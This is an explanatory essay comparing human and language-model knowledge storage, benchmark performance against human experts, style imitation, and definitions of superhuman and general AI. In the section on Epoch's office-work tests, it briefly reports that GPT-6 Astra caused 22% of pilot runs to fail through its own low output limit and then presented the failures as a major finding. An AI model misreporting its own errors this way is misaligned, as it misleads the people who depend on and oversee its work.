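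Expertise seems to take much longer to acquire than a rate of two bits per second suggests. Landauer estimated that storing a word takes 30 to 50 bits. If a chess pattern also takes 50 bits, then 50,000 patterns take 2.5 million bits, which a person could memorise in about 350 hours at that rate. Masters practise for thousands of hours. Part of the difference must come from forgetting and repetition, and part from skills such as calculation that a count of patterns leaves out. On the same assumption, the patterns for 250 fields the size of chess would take 625 million bits, which is within Landauer's lifetime total. Learning time therefore looks like a tighter limit than memory capacity, although the calculation is very rough.

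Memory alone would not stop someone from learning hundreds of languages. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates that an adult English speaker has learned about 12.5 million bits about the language. This total is the information needed to distinguish the sounds, word forms, meanings, word frequencies and grammar of English from plausible alternatives. Word meanings account for 12 million of the bits and grammar for only about 700. Eighty languages at 12.5 million bits each would fill a billion bits, but languages share many meanings, so a second language should take far fewer bits than the first.

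Landauer's total also depends on how fast people can take in information. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) reviews almost a century of measurements and puts the information throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. In its example of the game Twenty Questions, a player who takes a few seconds to think of one of about a million things has selected 20 bits, because an opponent can identify it with 20 yes-or-no questions. At 10 bits per second for 16 hours a day, even a person who forgot nothing would accumulate about 17 billion bits in 80 years.

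### Bits in networks

Researchers have also estimated how many bits a language model can store. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained networks on invented biographies of up to 20 million people. Each person's birth date, birth city, university and other details were random, so a network could reproduce them only by storing them. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the networks stored about two bits per parameter (parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts). When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored about one. At two bits per parameter, a network with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

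Morris and colleagues trained networks on random strings and measured how much shorter each string became when a compression program could use the trained network. They estimated that the networks could store about 3.6 bits per parameter, or about 25 billion bits for a network with 7 billion parameters. With real text, the networks stored details of individual passages until they ran out of room, then began to rely more on general patterns. These patterns save space because a network that has learned to add, for example, doesn't need to store every sum.

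These estimates may need revising. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier studies trained their networks too briefly and didn't tune the training settings enough. They tested sets of 45 to 49,920 random facts and looked for the narrowest network that could memorise each set perfectly. The width it needed, meaning the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. Larger sets still required more parameters, because the networks also had a table with one such list for every token, and the table grew along with the set of facts. The number of bits in a network's parameters limits how much information it can hold.

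Landauer's figure for a person and the storage capacity of a language model measure different things. Landauer estimated what people retain from ordinary study, while Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much a network can hold after it has seen the same facts a thousand times. Landauer stressed this difference in the title of a reply to critics, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). The ratio between the two figures is therefore a poor guide to how a person compares with a model. The largest model in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters, so at two bits each it could store 3.2 trillion bits, about 3,000 times Landauer's figure. Estimates of the brain's physical capacity, based on the number of connections between its cells, start at about 10 trillion bits, more than that model could store. They are probably poor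 guides too, because nobody knows how many of those connections store memories.

The human figure also leaves out some of what people learn. For example, Merkle notes that Landauer didn't measure the information in learning to ride a bicycle. The amount of expertise a bit can store also varies. Li points out that a founding year takes about nine bits if it could be any of 500 years. Grammar is useful in nearly every sentence, and Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that all of English grammar takes about as many bits as 80 founding years.

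A network may also use up its capacity on junk text. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk and presented each useful fact only 100 times, the network's capacity for useful knowledge fell by a factor of 20. When they put a label such as a website's name in front of the useful text, capacity fell by only a factor of two, because the network learned which source contained useful knowledge.

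Li tested the limits of storage in real models with 1,400 questions about facts that are hard to work out by reasoning, divided into seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 models with published sizes, the share of correct answers rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the number of parameters. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the subfield and one real piece of work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations. Li did not test people, but that scientist's colleagues would find the question easy. A model can therefore store far more facts than any one person knows and still lack facts that thousands of people know.

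### How people score outside their own field

Tests with human baselines avoid the problem of comparing bits, because people and models answer the same questions. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks et al., 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from practice exams and similar material. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. Workers without special training, recruited through Mechanical Turk, scored 34.5%.

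The researchers put expert level at 89.8%, but no expert sat the whole test. Where exam statistics existed, they used the score of a candidate at the 95th percentile, which was about 87% for the US medical licensing exam. Elsewhere they made an educated guess. The result estimates how strong candidates would score if each answered only the questions in their own field, such as medicine or law. Any one of them would presumably do much worse on the whole test.

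*GPQA* (2023), by David Rein and colleagues, is a better test of how far expertise carries over, because it compares specialists with other highly educated people. People who had or were pursuing doctorates in biology, physics or chemistry wrote difficult four-option questions, 448 of which make up the main set. Other specialists in the same field answered 65% correctly, or 74% when the researchers discounted clear mistakes that the specialists recognised afterwards. Non-specialists, who had or were pursuing doctorates in other fields, answered 34% correctly. They spent an average of more than 30 minutes per question and could search the web freely, but could not use AI assistants.

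The gap is this large partly because the question writers earned bonuses for questions that specialists got right and non-specialists got wrong. Typical exam questions would probably produce a smaller gap. Even so, people with a scientific education, half an hour and a search engine scored only nine points above chance. Looking up an answer often requires knowing the field well enough to recognise which facts matter, and people take years to learn that.

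Released models now score above 90% on both MMLU and GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 especially difficult GPQA questions. These scores are above the specialist baselines on both tests, although some of that performance may come from later training.

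## How much expertise each field and style demands of a predictor

The argument from breadth assumes that the best prediction of an expert's text uses what the expert knows. A predictor can anticipate much of any expert text without that knowledge. The more common the field is in the corpus, the more strongly training rewards the predictor for learning what it needs to predict the rest. A high exam score shows that a model knows a subject, but it doesn't measure how well the model predicts experts' writing.

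### The words of an expert paragraph

Consider an invented passage in the manner of a geology paper:

> The sample contains glaucophane and lawsonite, which together indicate high pressure and low temperature. Lawsonite survives only as inclusions in garnet, so the rock probably warmed on its way back to the surface. We therefore dated the garnet rather than the mica.

Glaucophane and lawsonite are minerals that form when cold rock sinks deep into the Earth. Lawsonite breaks down if the rock then warms up, except where it is sealed inside garnet. Warming can also reset the radioactive clock in mica, so garnet gives a more reliable date for when the rock was at depth.

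The table sorts the 42 words by the least specialised knowledge needed to predict each one fairly well from the words before it. Another reader might classify a few of them differently.

| What makes the word predictable | Words | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and everyday English | the, and, which, as, in, on, its, way, back, to, than | 16 |
| Habits of scientific papers | sample, contains, together, indicate, so, rock, probably, we, therefore, rather | 10 |
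| Textbook geology | lawsonite (first use), high, pressure, low, temperature, inclusions, garnet (first use), surface | 8 |
| An expert's judgement | warmed, dated, garnet (second use), mica | 4 |
| Only the rock itself | glaucophane, lawsonite (second use), survives, only | 4 |

More than half of the words can be predicted without knowing any geology. A student who has taken a course on metamorphic rocks could guess most of the textbook words, since glaucophane and lawsonite often occur together. To predict "warmed", a reader has to work out what the missing lawsonite implies about the rock's history, and predicting the last sentence requires knowing which mineral a careful geologist would trust. The words in the bottom row come from examining the sample under a microscope. Another expert could narrow them to a few plausible minerals but couldn't know which ones this sample contained.

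Few words in the passage depend on expertise, but those words are hard to predict without it. Suppose knowing textbook geology makes each of the eight words that depend on it four times as probable, saving two bits per word, and expert judgement saves three bits on each of the four words that depend on it. The total saving is 16 + 12 = 28 bits. At three quarters of a word per token, the passage has about 56 tokens, so expertise saves half a bit per token on average.

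A predictor can get part of that saving without a geologist's understanding. If the paper's abstract has already mentioned the age of the garnet, the predictor can get "garnet" by repeating a word from earlier in the document. If hundreds of papers describe similar inclusions and then date the garnet, a network can learn this pattern without learning the reason for it. The pattern fails on an unusual sample, such as one whose garnet contains too little of the radioactive element to date. Only a predictor that knew why geologists prefer garnet would expect them to date something else. Such samples are rare, so a network can probably get most of the reward in a field without full expertise. The best possible predictor would need full expertise, because it has to do well on the unusual samples too.

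Fields must differ a great deal in how much of their text is set phrases and how much depends on reasoning. A standard lease is mostly set phrases, while almost every line of a new mathematical proof depends on reasoning from the lines before it.

### What a rare field is worth in training

Suppose one token in 100,000 comes from a particular field, and expertise saves half a bit on each of them, as in the geology passage. Learning the field lowers the average loss by 0.000005 bits per token, which nobody would notice on a graph of training progress. But a corpus of ten trillion tokens contains 100 million tokens from that field, so expertise saves 50 million bits in total, four times Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate of all the information an adult has learned about the English language.

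Whether a field is worth learning depends on how much of the network's capacity the knowledge would use. The next table assumes it would use 2.5 million bits, roughly the amount needed to store a chess master's 50,000 patterns.

| Field's share of the corpus | Tokens in the field | Bits saved in total | Bits saved per bit stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 billion | 5 billion | 2,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 million | 50 million | 20 |
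| 1 in 100 million | 100,000 | 50,000 | 0.02 |

A network with limited capacity gets the lowest loss by storing knowledge in order of how many bits it saves per bit stored, until the capacity runs out. The common field comes early in that order, and the field in the middle row is stored only if the network is large enough. The rarest field saves far fewer bits than it would take to store, so a network with little capacity does better with a crude version of it, perhaps a few dozen technical terms. A network with spare capacity may learn the rest anyway.

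Real training only approximates this order. Each training step might process ten million tokens, of which about 100 on average would come from the field in the middle row, and the network may gradually forget what it learns from them while it trains on everything else. Fields also share knowledge, so a network that has learned the common branches of chemistry needs little extra capacity for a rare one, but it has to learn a craft with its own tools and vocabulary almost from scratch. Developers also change each field's share of the training text when they filter out junk or repeat text they consider valuable.

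*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), by Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues, provides the classic evidence that rarity matters. For each trivia question, the researchers counted the documents in a model's training corpus that mentioned both the question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of the questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. When the researchers retrained a smaller model without some of the relevant documents, its accuracy on the affected questions fell, which suggests that the documents themselves made the difference rather than some other feature of well-known subjects.

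BLOOM is a very old model, but later experiments with invented biographies and obscure computer scientists fit the same pattern. Larger networks have learned more of the rare facts, as one would expect if networks learned facts in order from most to least common. Kandpal and colleagues found that a model depended much less on its training data when given relevant documents with the question. A chatbot with a search engine can therefore make up for gaps in what its network has learned.

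### Follow-up questions and complete lists

A model could know one fact about everything without knowing any subject well. *DepthCharge* (Sheppert, 2026) tests for this with a method like an oral exam. A program asks the model a question, then asks about a concept the model mentioned in a correct answer. A model that mentions influenza viruses might next have to explain which mutations make them resistant to the drug Tamiflu. Rounds one to three test common knowledge, rounds four to six textbook knowledge, rounds seven to nine professional knowledge, and later rounds specialist knowledge. Each round has 30 questions. The program looks up a fact before it writes each question, and another language model checks whether the answer contains that fact.

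The score rewards a model for staying accurate through many rounds. If A(i) is the share of correct answers in round i, then

S(d) = A(1) × A(2) × … × A(d)

is the chance that a line of questioning survives to round d without an error, and the depth score is S(1) + S(2) + S(3) and so on. A model with accuracies of 80%, 50% and 50% in three rounds has survival figures of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and a depth score of 1.4. Testing stops once survival falls below 0.2.

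Sheppert ran the test on five commercial models, labelled A to E, in four subjects. They correctly answered 92% to 100% of the common-knowledge questions, 52% to 84% of the textbook questions and 17% to 77% of the professional ones. The table gives their depth scores and the rank each of the first four models had on both MMLU and GPQA.

| Model | Rank on MMLU and GPQA | Medicine | Constitutional law | Ancient Rome | Quantum computing | Average |
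|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 7.55 | 6.49 | 4.96 | 5.33 | 6.08 |
| B | 2 | 5.41 | 4.16 | 5.36 | 5.06 | 5.00 |
| C | 3 | 5.17 | 5.22 | 4.79 | 6.06 | 5.31 |
| D | 4 | 4.85 | 6.94 | 5.24 | 6.21 | 5.81 |
| E | – | 3.52 | 3.62 | 4.07 | 3.45 | 3.67 |

Of the four models, Model B ranks second on the broad exams and Model D ranks last, but their positions are reversed in depth. No model is best in every subject. Model D answered 62% of the professional questions on quantum computing correctly but only 20% of those on medicine.

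Sheppert concludes that breadth and depth are distinct capabilities, but four models are weak evidence for this, especially since the same one came first on both measures. The questions also differed between models, because each model's answers determined what it was asked next. With 30 questions in a round, an accuracy of 50% could easily be off by 17 percentage points, and when Sheppert had three language models grade the same 100 answers, all three agreed on only 77. The drop from common to professional questions is much too large for such errors to explain. But no people took the test, so it can't show how a doctor or a constitutional lawyer would do under the same questioning.

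Experts also know when a list in their subject is complete. A chemist can name the noble gases and be sure that none is missing. *KnowledgeBerg* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tests models on complete lists like this from 10 domains. It contains 1,183 lists, with a median length of 12 items, and 4,800 multiple-choice questions that require reasoning over a whole list. One example involves sorting all 88 official constellations into groups, counting each group and comparing the totals. Each question has eight to ten options, so guessing would score between 10% and 12.5%.

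Eleven open models, with between 0.8 billion and 70 billion parameters, did badly at both parts. In reproducing the lists, they scored between 5 and 37 on F1, a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missing and wrong items. They scored between 16% and 44% on the reasoning questions. Scores on the two parts were almost unrelated. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B produced the most complete lists but came fifth in reasoning, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B was the best at reasoning with an F1 score of only 12.

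To find the cause of the errors, Zhang and colleagues gave the models the complete, correct list, which raised their average on the reasoning questions only from 31.9% to 33.9%. Prompting them to reason step by step instead raised it to 34.1%, and doing both raised it to 46.8%. So the models lacked some of the facts, but they also had trouble using facts they were given. Google's Gemini-3-Flash, a stronger closed model, reached 65% with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers read 100 of its remaining mistakes and attributed 42 to missing knowledge, 38 to faulty reasoning and 17 to failure to recognise what the question required.

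The best models are now much better than all of these, so we can't infer much about them from the scores. The gaps in these models' knowledge are more interesting. Few documents list every member of a set, and many mention two or three in passing, so a predictor mostly needs to know which items are likely to come next. It gains little from knowing that its list is complete. This may be one reason for the gaps, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

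The same benchmark gives some evidence on rare languages, which are a kind of rare field. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 39% on the reasoning questions in 12 widely used languages and 36% in Swahili and Telugu. Microsoft's Phi-4-14B fell further, from 35% to 26%. Both models evidently carry over a good deal of subject knowledge from languages with more text. But Google Translate produced the non-English questions, and nobody checked most of the translations thoroughly, so bad translations may explain some of the drop.

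### Exams, freelance projects and office work

Broad exams have become much harder since MMLU. *SuperGPQA*, released in February 2025 by the open research community M-A-P, has 26,529 questions in 285 graduate subfields, including parts of agriculture and light industry that most tests leave out. The highest score at release was 61.8%, by the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

The best-known of the harder exams is Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. More than 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, wrote its 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, and the organisers rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark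 Leaderboard*, correctly answering 55.5% of the 2,158 text-only questions. Because of how the questions were selected, the score is not an estimate of how much expert knowledge a model has. But no single contributor could have come close to it, since hardly anyone can answer such questions outside their own subject.

Even the strongest models are better in some fields than in others. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, with separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

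Unlike exam questions, paid work usually doesn't have short answers that somebody already knows. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, collected from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. In one, described by Import AI (2026), the client wants a model of an existing engagement ring. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare each AI result with the one a paid professional delivered, and that the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

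The best system's score on the benchmark rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. AI now matches professionals on about two in five of the benchmark's projects, though a year earlier the results looked like proof that its skills were shallow. The benchmark is still a weak test of what prediction requires, because most of a designer's skill with 3D software is tacit and never appears in a text corpus.

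Epoch AI has tested models on work that depends more on reading, writing and judgement. Its staff took tasks from their own jobs, such as planning research projects and designing charts, and graded the results by the standards they apply to each other. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Both did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models it was studying.

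The follow-up a few weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), covered six models and found that none met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's combined benchmark scale. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

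These failures resemble the fourth row of the geology table. Recognising a faulty setup, or knowing which of ten results matters, takes the same kind of judgement as the geologist's choice of garnet over mica. Such judgements determine only a few words in a finished paper, and the discarded attempts behind them are rarely published. Prediction may therefore teach models this kind of judgement less well than it teaches them facts, but the results can't establish this, because every model tested had been through later training.

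Later training makes all of these scores indirect evidence about prediction, and it can distort them in either direction. A base model with the same knowledge might do far worse on the same exam because it might continue the page with a wrong answer or another question. A released model's failures may come from habits it acquired after learning to predict. The jump from 2.5% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index took 13 months. People can't have written enough new text in that time to explain it, so most of the gain probably comes from better training methods, larger or more efficient networks, and better tools.

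A more direct test would have base models and specialists predict the same new papers, token by token, in many narrow fields. Uncheatable Eval tests models on new text, but it has no scores for people, and its categories are as broad as mathematics or news.

### Imitating a writer's style

Knowing a subject may save a predictor several bits on a single technical term. An author's style consists largely of small choices, such as whether to write "perhaps" or "maybe", or whether to use a semicolon or a full stop. Knowing the style saves only a fraction of a bit on each choice, but there are a great many of them.

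Familiarity with an author's writing measurably improves prediction. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025), Harrison Stropkay and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on each of eight authors' books. Each network predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others. The method also confirmed that Ruth Plumly Thompson wrote the fifteenth Oz book, which was first published under L. Frank Baum's name. Favourite subjects and names probably helped the networks, as well as style. The experiment is still direct evidence about prediction, because the networks had no later training.

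Writing in someone's style is harder than predicting it. A predictor sees the author's real words before predicting each next one, while an imitator has to continue from its own, and one cliché can give it away. Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon compared AI with people at this task in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025). Graduates of creative writing programmes and three leading chatbots wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Expert readers then chose between the passages without knowing who or what had written them.

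When the chatbots worked from instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the imitations written by humans. The odds ratio for choosing the AI's passage as closer to the author's style was 0.16, where 1 would mean no preference. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the odds ratio rose to 8.16, and the experts also came to prefer the AI's passages for writing quality, by a smaller margin. The best AI-detection software flagged 97% of the passages produced from instructions and examples, and 3% of those produced after the further training.

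The researchers attribute the reversal to the disappearance of typical AI mannerisms, such as frequent clichés. Those mannerisms plausibly come in large part from later training. If so, the first result understated what the underlying network could do. But the extra training also gave the model much more of each author's text to learn from, so the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. The human competitors were also imitators, so the result shows that the model did better than trained writers at sounding like a famous novelist, which is a much smaller achievement than writing as well as the novelist over a whole book.

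Ordinary people are harder to imitate. In *Catch Me If You Can? Not Yet* (2025), Zhengxiang Wang and colleagues gave models a few writing samples from each of more than 400 real authors and had them write new text in each one's style. They scored the results with software that identifies authors, compares styles and detects AI writing. The models came reasonably close in news articles and emails but struggled with blogs and forum posts. Writers have much more freedom in a forum post than in news or email, where a model that follows the genre's strong conventions already matches most of an individual's style.

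A few examples may not be enough for visual style either. Hong and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 many samples of Epoch's charts and asked for a new one. It produced a cluttered graph, while Epoch's designer had made a simple one.

For a predictor, the style of an obscure writer is an extreme case of a rare field. Suppose a blogger has 50,000 tokens in the corpus, and knowing their habits would save a twentieth of a bit on each. That saves 2,500 bits in total, about what Landauer estimated a person needs to store 50 to 80 words. A network would gain almost nothing by memorising the habits of each such blogger. It would do better to learn how people's styles vary in general, then work out the blogger's habits from the first few paragraphs of each post. Memorising a famous author's habits may be more useful, because their books, along with quotations, parodies and criticism, may supply millions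 of tokens.

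## What it means to outperform humans

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which means it matched or beat the paid freelancer on about 99 of the 240 projects. Few people, if any, could do professional work on 99 projects spread across architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. So the model did worse overall than the freelancers hired for each project, but probably better than any one person would have done on all of them.

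### Four standards

Cunningham calls a system superhuman if it can answer some question better than any human can, then gives four standards that make this idea exact for questions with numerical answers. Let a be the right answer to a question, c the computer's answer, and hᵢ the answer of person i in a group of m people. The error on a question is the squared difference from the right answer, and E is the average over all the questions. The computer meets a standard if its average error, E[(c − a)²], is no greater than the amount in the right-hand column.

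| Standard | Cunningham's name | Error to match or beat |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | Weak | (1/m) Σᵢ E[(hᵢ − a)²] |
| Averaged answer | Medium | E[((1/m) Σᵢ hᵢ − a)²] |
| Best person | Strong | minᵢ E[(hᵢ − a)²] |
| Best per question | Super-strong | E[minᵢ (hᵢ − a)²] |

Cunningham's formula for the best-per-question standard takes the minimum before squaring, so it would always select the highest answer anyone gave instead of the one closest to the truth. The formula in the table follows his verbal description of the standard.

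The best-person and best-per-question standards differ only in the order of the minimum and the average. For the best-person standard, an examiner averages each person's errors over the whole exam and then takes the lowest average. For the best-per-question standard, the examiner takes the lowest error on each question and then averages those errors. The best-person standard therefore relies on one person's expertise for every text, while the best-per-question standard can use a different person's expertise for each text.

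Suppose two people guess how many sweets are in a jar that holds 100. The table shows the squared errors for two pairs of guesses.

| Guesses | Average person | Averaged answer | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 and 140 | 800 | 400 | 0 |

If the true value is 100 and two people guess 90 and 110, their errors cancel, so the averaged answer is harder to beat than either guess. If they instead guess 100 and 140, the average is 120, and the better guesser is harder to beat. This is why Cunningham says that the averaged-answer and best-person standards cannot be ranked. The averaged answer is never easier to beat than the average person, however, because the average person's squared error equals the averaged answer's squared error plus the variance of the guesses. For guesses of 100 and 140, that is 400 + 400 = 800.

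Despite the name "super-strong," a system can meet the best-per-question standard without meeting all the others. If the only question has the answer 100 and two people guess 90 and 110, a computer that guesses 95 has a squared error of 25. It beats both people, whose squared errors are 100, but loses to their average, which is exactly right.

Cunningham thinks that a system trained to imitate people can easily meet every standard except best per question, by averaging out random errors and combining different people's expertise. Under his formula a tie is enough, so a perfect copy of the best person on each question would meet that standard too. He argues that to do strictly better, the system would have to combine what several people know into an answer none of them could give, start from better assumptions about what patterns to expect, or exploit knowledge that people use but cannot put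 into words. This list seems to omit simple averaging, which beats both people when they guess 90 and 110 and the true answer is 100.

Some questions have no right answer independent of human judgement. Cunningham's example is the meaning of a sentence, which depends on how people understand it. In content moderation, the right answer may be whatever most of the paid raters decide, or whatever a senior employee decides after reflection. A system can beat the average rater at such tasks by being more consistent, but it can't be more correct than the people whose judgement defines the right answer.

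### Three specialists and a generalist

Suppose a geologist, a lawyer and a poet take an exam with equal numbers of questions about geology, law and poetry. Each scores 90% in their own field and 30% in each of the other two, for an average of 50%. A generalist system scores 85% in all three fields.

Answers here are right or wrong, so they have no numerical average, and the nearest equivalent is a vote. If the three people's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two of them answer a law question correctly is

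0.9 × (1 − 0.7²) + 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.468

The vote does slightly worse than each of its members does alone, because two people who don't know the answer can outvote the one who does. The chance that at least one of the three is right is

1 − 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.951

| Comparison | Score to beat | Generalist, at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 50% | Wins |
| Vote of the three people | 46.8% | Wins |
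| Best single person | 50% | Wins |
| Right specialist in each field | 90% | Loses |
| Whoever is right on each question | 95.1% | Loses |

The generalist beats every person by 35 points and loses to the right specialist in every field.

The last row is higher than 90% because it counts the group's lucky guesses. If the geologist gets a law question right when the lawyer gets it wrong, the geologist counts as the best person on that question. With thousands of people guessing at four-option questions, somebody would be right nearly every time, and no system could do better. A more useful version of the best-per-question standard selects, before anyone answers, the person most likely to be right. In the example that person is always the specialist in the field, so the score to beat is 90%.

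The estimated expert level on MMLU is one such figure. Released models have passed it, so they meet a fairly strict standard on multiple-choice exams, but they fall well short of the equivalent standard on freelance projects.

The result also depends on the mix of questions. If law makes up a share x of the exam and the other two fields make up the rest, the lawyer's score in per cent is

90x + 30(1 − x) = 30 + 60x

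The lawyer's score exceeds the generalist's 85% once law makes up more than 55/60, or about 92%, of the exam. On an exam that is 95% law, the lawyer scores 87% and beats the generalist, even though neither has learned or forgotten anything. A law firm might reasonably prefer the lawyer, while a public library with a general enquiry desk should prefer the generalist.

A weaker generalist loses its lead much sooner. One that scored 70% in every field would lose to the lawyer once law made up more than two thirds of the questions. One that scored 51% would still beat all three people on the balanced exam, but would lose to the lawyer if law's share rose from a third to more than 35%. A claim that a system beats every individual is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large its lead is and who chose the questions.

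Whether a model outperforms humans depends just as much on which people it is compared with. Cunningham describes a test of difficult mathematics problems. A computer science doctoral student who didn't especially like mathematics scored about 40%, a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%, and the best model at the time scored 84%.

People also need a reason to do their best. In an experiment that Cunningham cites, raters preferred a model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. The raters had explicit criteria, but as far as he could tell, the human writers had no explicit incentive to meet them. The model may have done better partly because only it was trained to meet those criteria.

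### Superintelligence and general intelligence

Well-known definitions of advanced AI differ on how much breadth should count. A system might match a typical specialist in every field, work at about the same speed, and have no skill that people lack. It would meet the best-person standard on any reasonably balanced exam, because nobody is a specialist in everything, but it would not meet the best-per-question standard, because many specialists are better than the typical one.

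The philosopher Nick Bostrom set a far higher bar in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), where he defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects and do much worse than one person in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. This objection doesn't apply to the system with typical specialist skills, since a user could talk to it about any subject. But it still isn't a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, because the best people in every field are better than it is.

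Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and is especially good at tasks that they can divide among themselves.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

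None of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence is simply breadth. The system is no faster than a person and has no new kind of ability, so it has neither speed nor quality superintelligence. Collective superintelligence comes closest, since organisations owe much of their power to members who know different things. But Bostrom also requires it to vastly outperform every existing organisation, and a large university already has typical specialists in most academic fields. The guide suggests that a sufficiently fast single mind could do almost anything a group could. The one possible exception it gives is a group whose members have diverse knowledge and approaches, and even there a single fast system might use different approaches at different times.

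*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposes a scale that rates the depth and breadth of an AI system's abilities separately. It describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The scale measures depth by performance, with five levels above "No AI". For breadth, it divides systems into narrow ones, built for a defined set of tasks, and general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks.

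| Level | Performance | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish |

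The percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill, so a system that drafts contracts is compared with people who can draft contracts, not with the general public. A general system is rated at the highest level that it meets or exceeds on most tasks. In September 2023, the researchers placed ChatGPT and its rivals at Level 1 because these systems were competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other tasks.

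A system that matched the typical specialist in every field would be at Level 2, "Competent AGI". One that matched the best specialist in every field would reach only Level 4, because a tie does not count as outperforming everyone. The scale compares the system with people one task at a time, so having all the skills together does not raise its performance level unless a single task requires all of them. If "answer a question on any academic subject" counted as one task, a broad system could be superhuman at it without being superhuman at any one subject.

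Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong on the list and what share of them a system must pass. They also ask whether people should have tools during the comparison, and point out that a human driver without any modern safety technology would be an uninformative baseline for self-driving cars. Allowing tools could make it harder to call broad AI systems superhuman, because a lawyer who can consult such a system about geology and poetry is a much stronger competitor than a lawyer alone.

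The DeepMind scale also measures breadth only coarsely. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that it treats generality as all or nothing. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they propose five levels based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the DeepMind scale, finds that existing tests neither cover the full breadth of human cognition nor include robust comparisons with human performance.

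Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, adds time and teamwork to the comparison with humans in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. He calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. For example, a one-minute AGI would have to answer questions about short passages, and a one-month AGI would have to supervise large projects. A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n people working together for time t. Ngo usually thinks of superintelligence as a system that could beat all 8 billion people working together for a year.

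A system at the level of a typical specialist would be on the borderline of t-AGI, since it would beat about half the experts in each field. Whether it could beat a group depends on how many fields the contest covers. One outstanding lawyer is enough to defeat it on a law question, but even a large team could lose to it on a broad exam.

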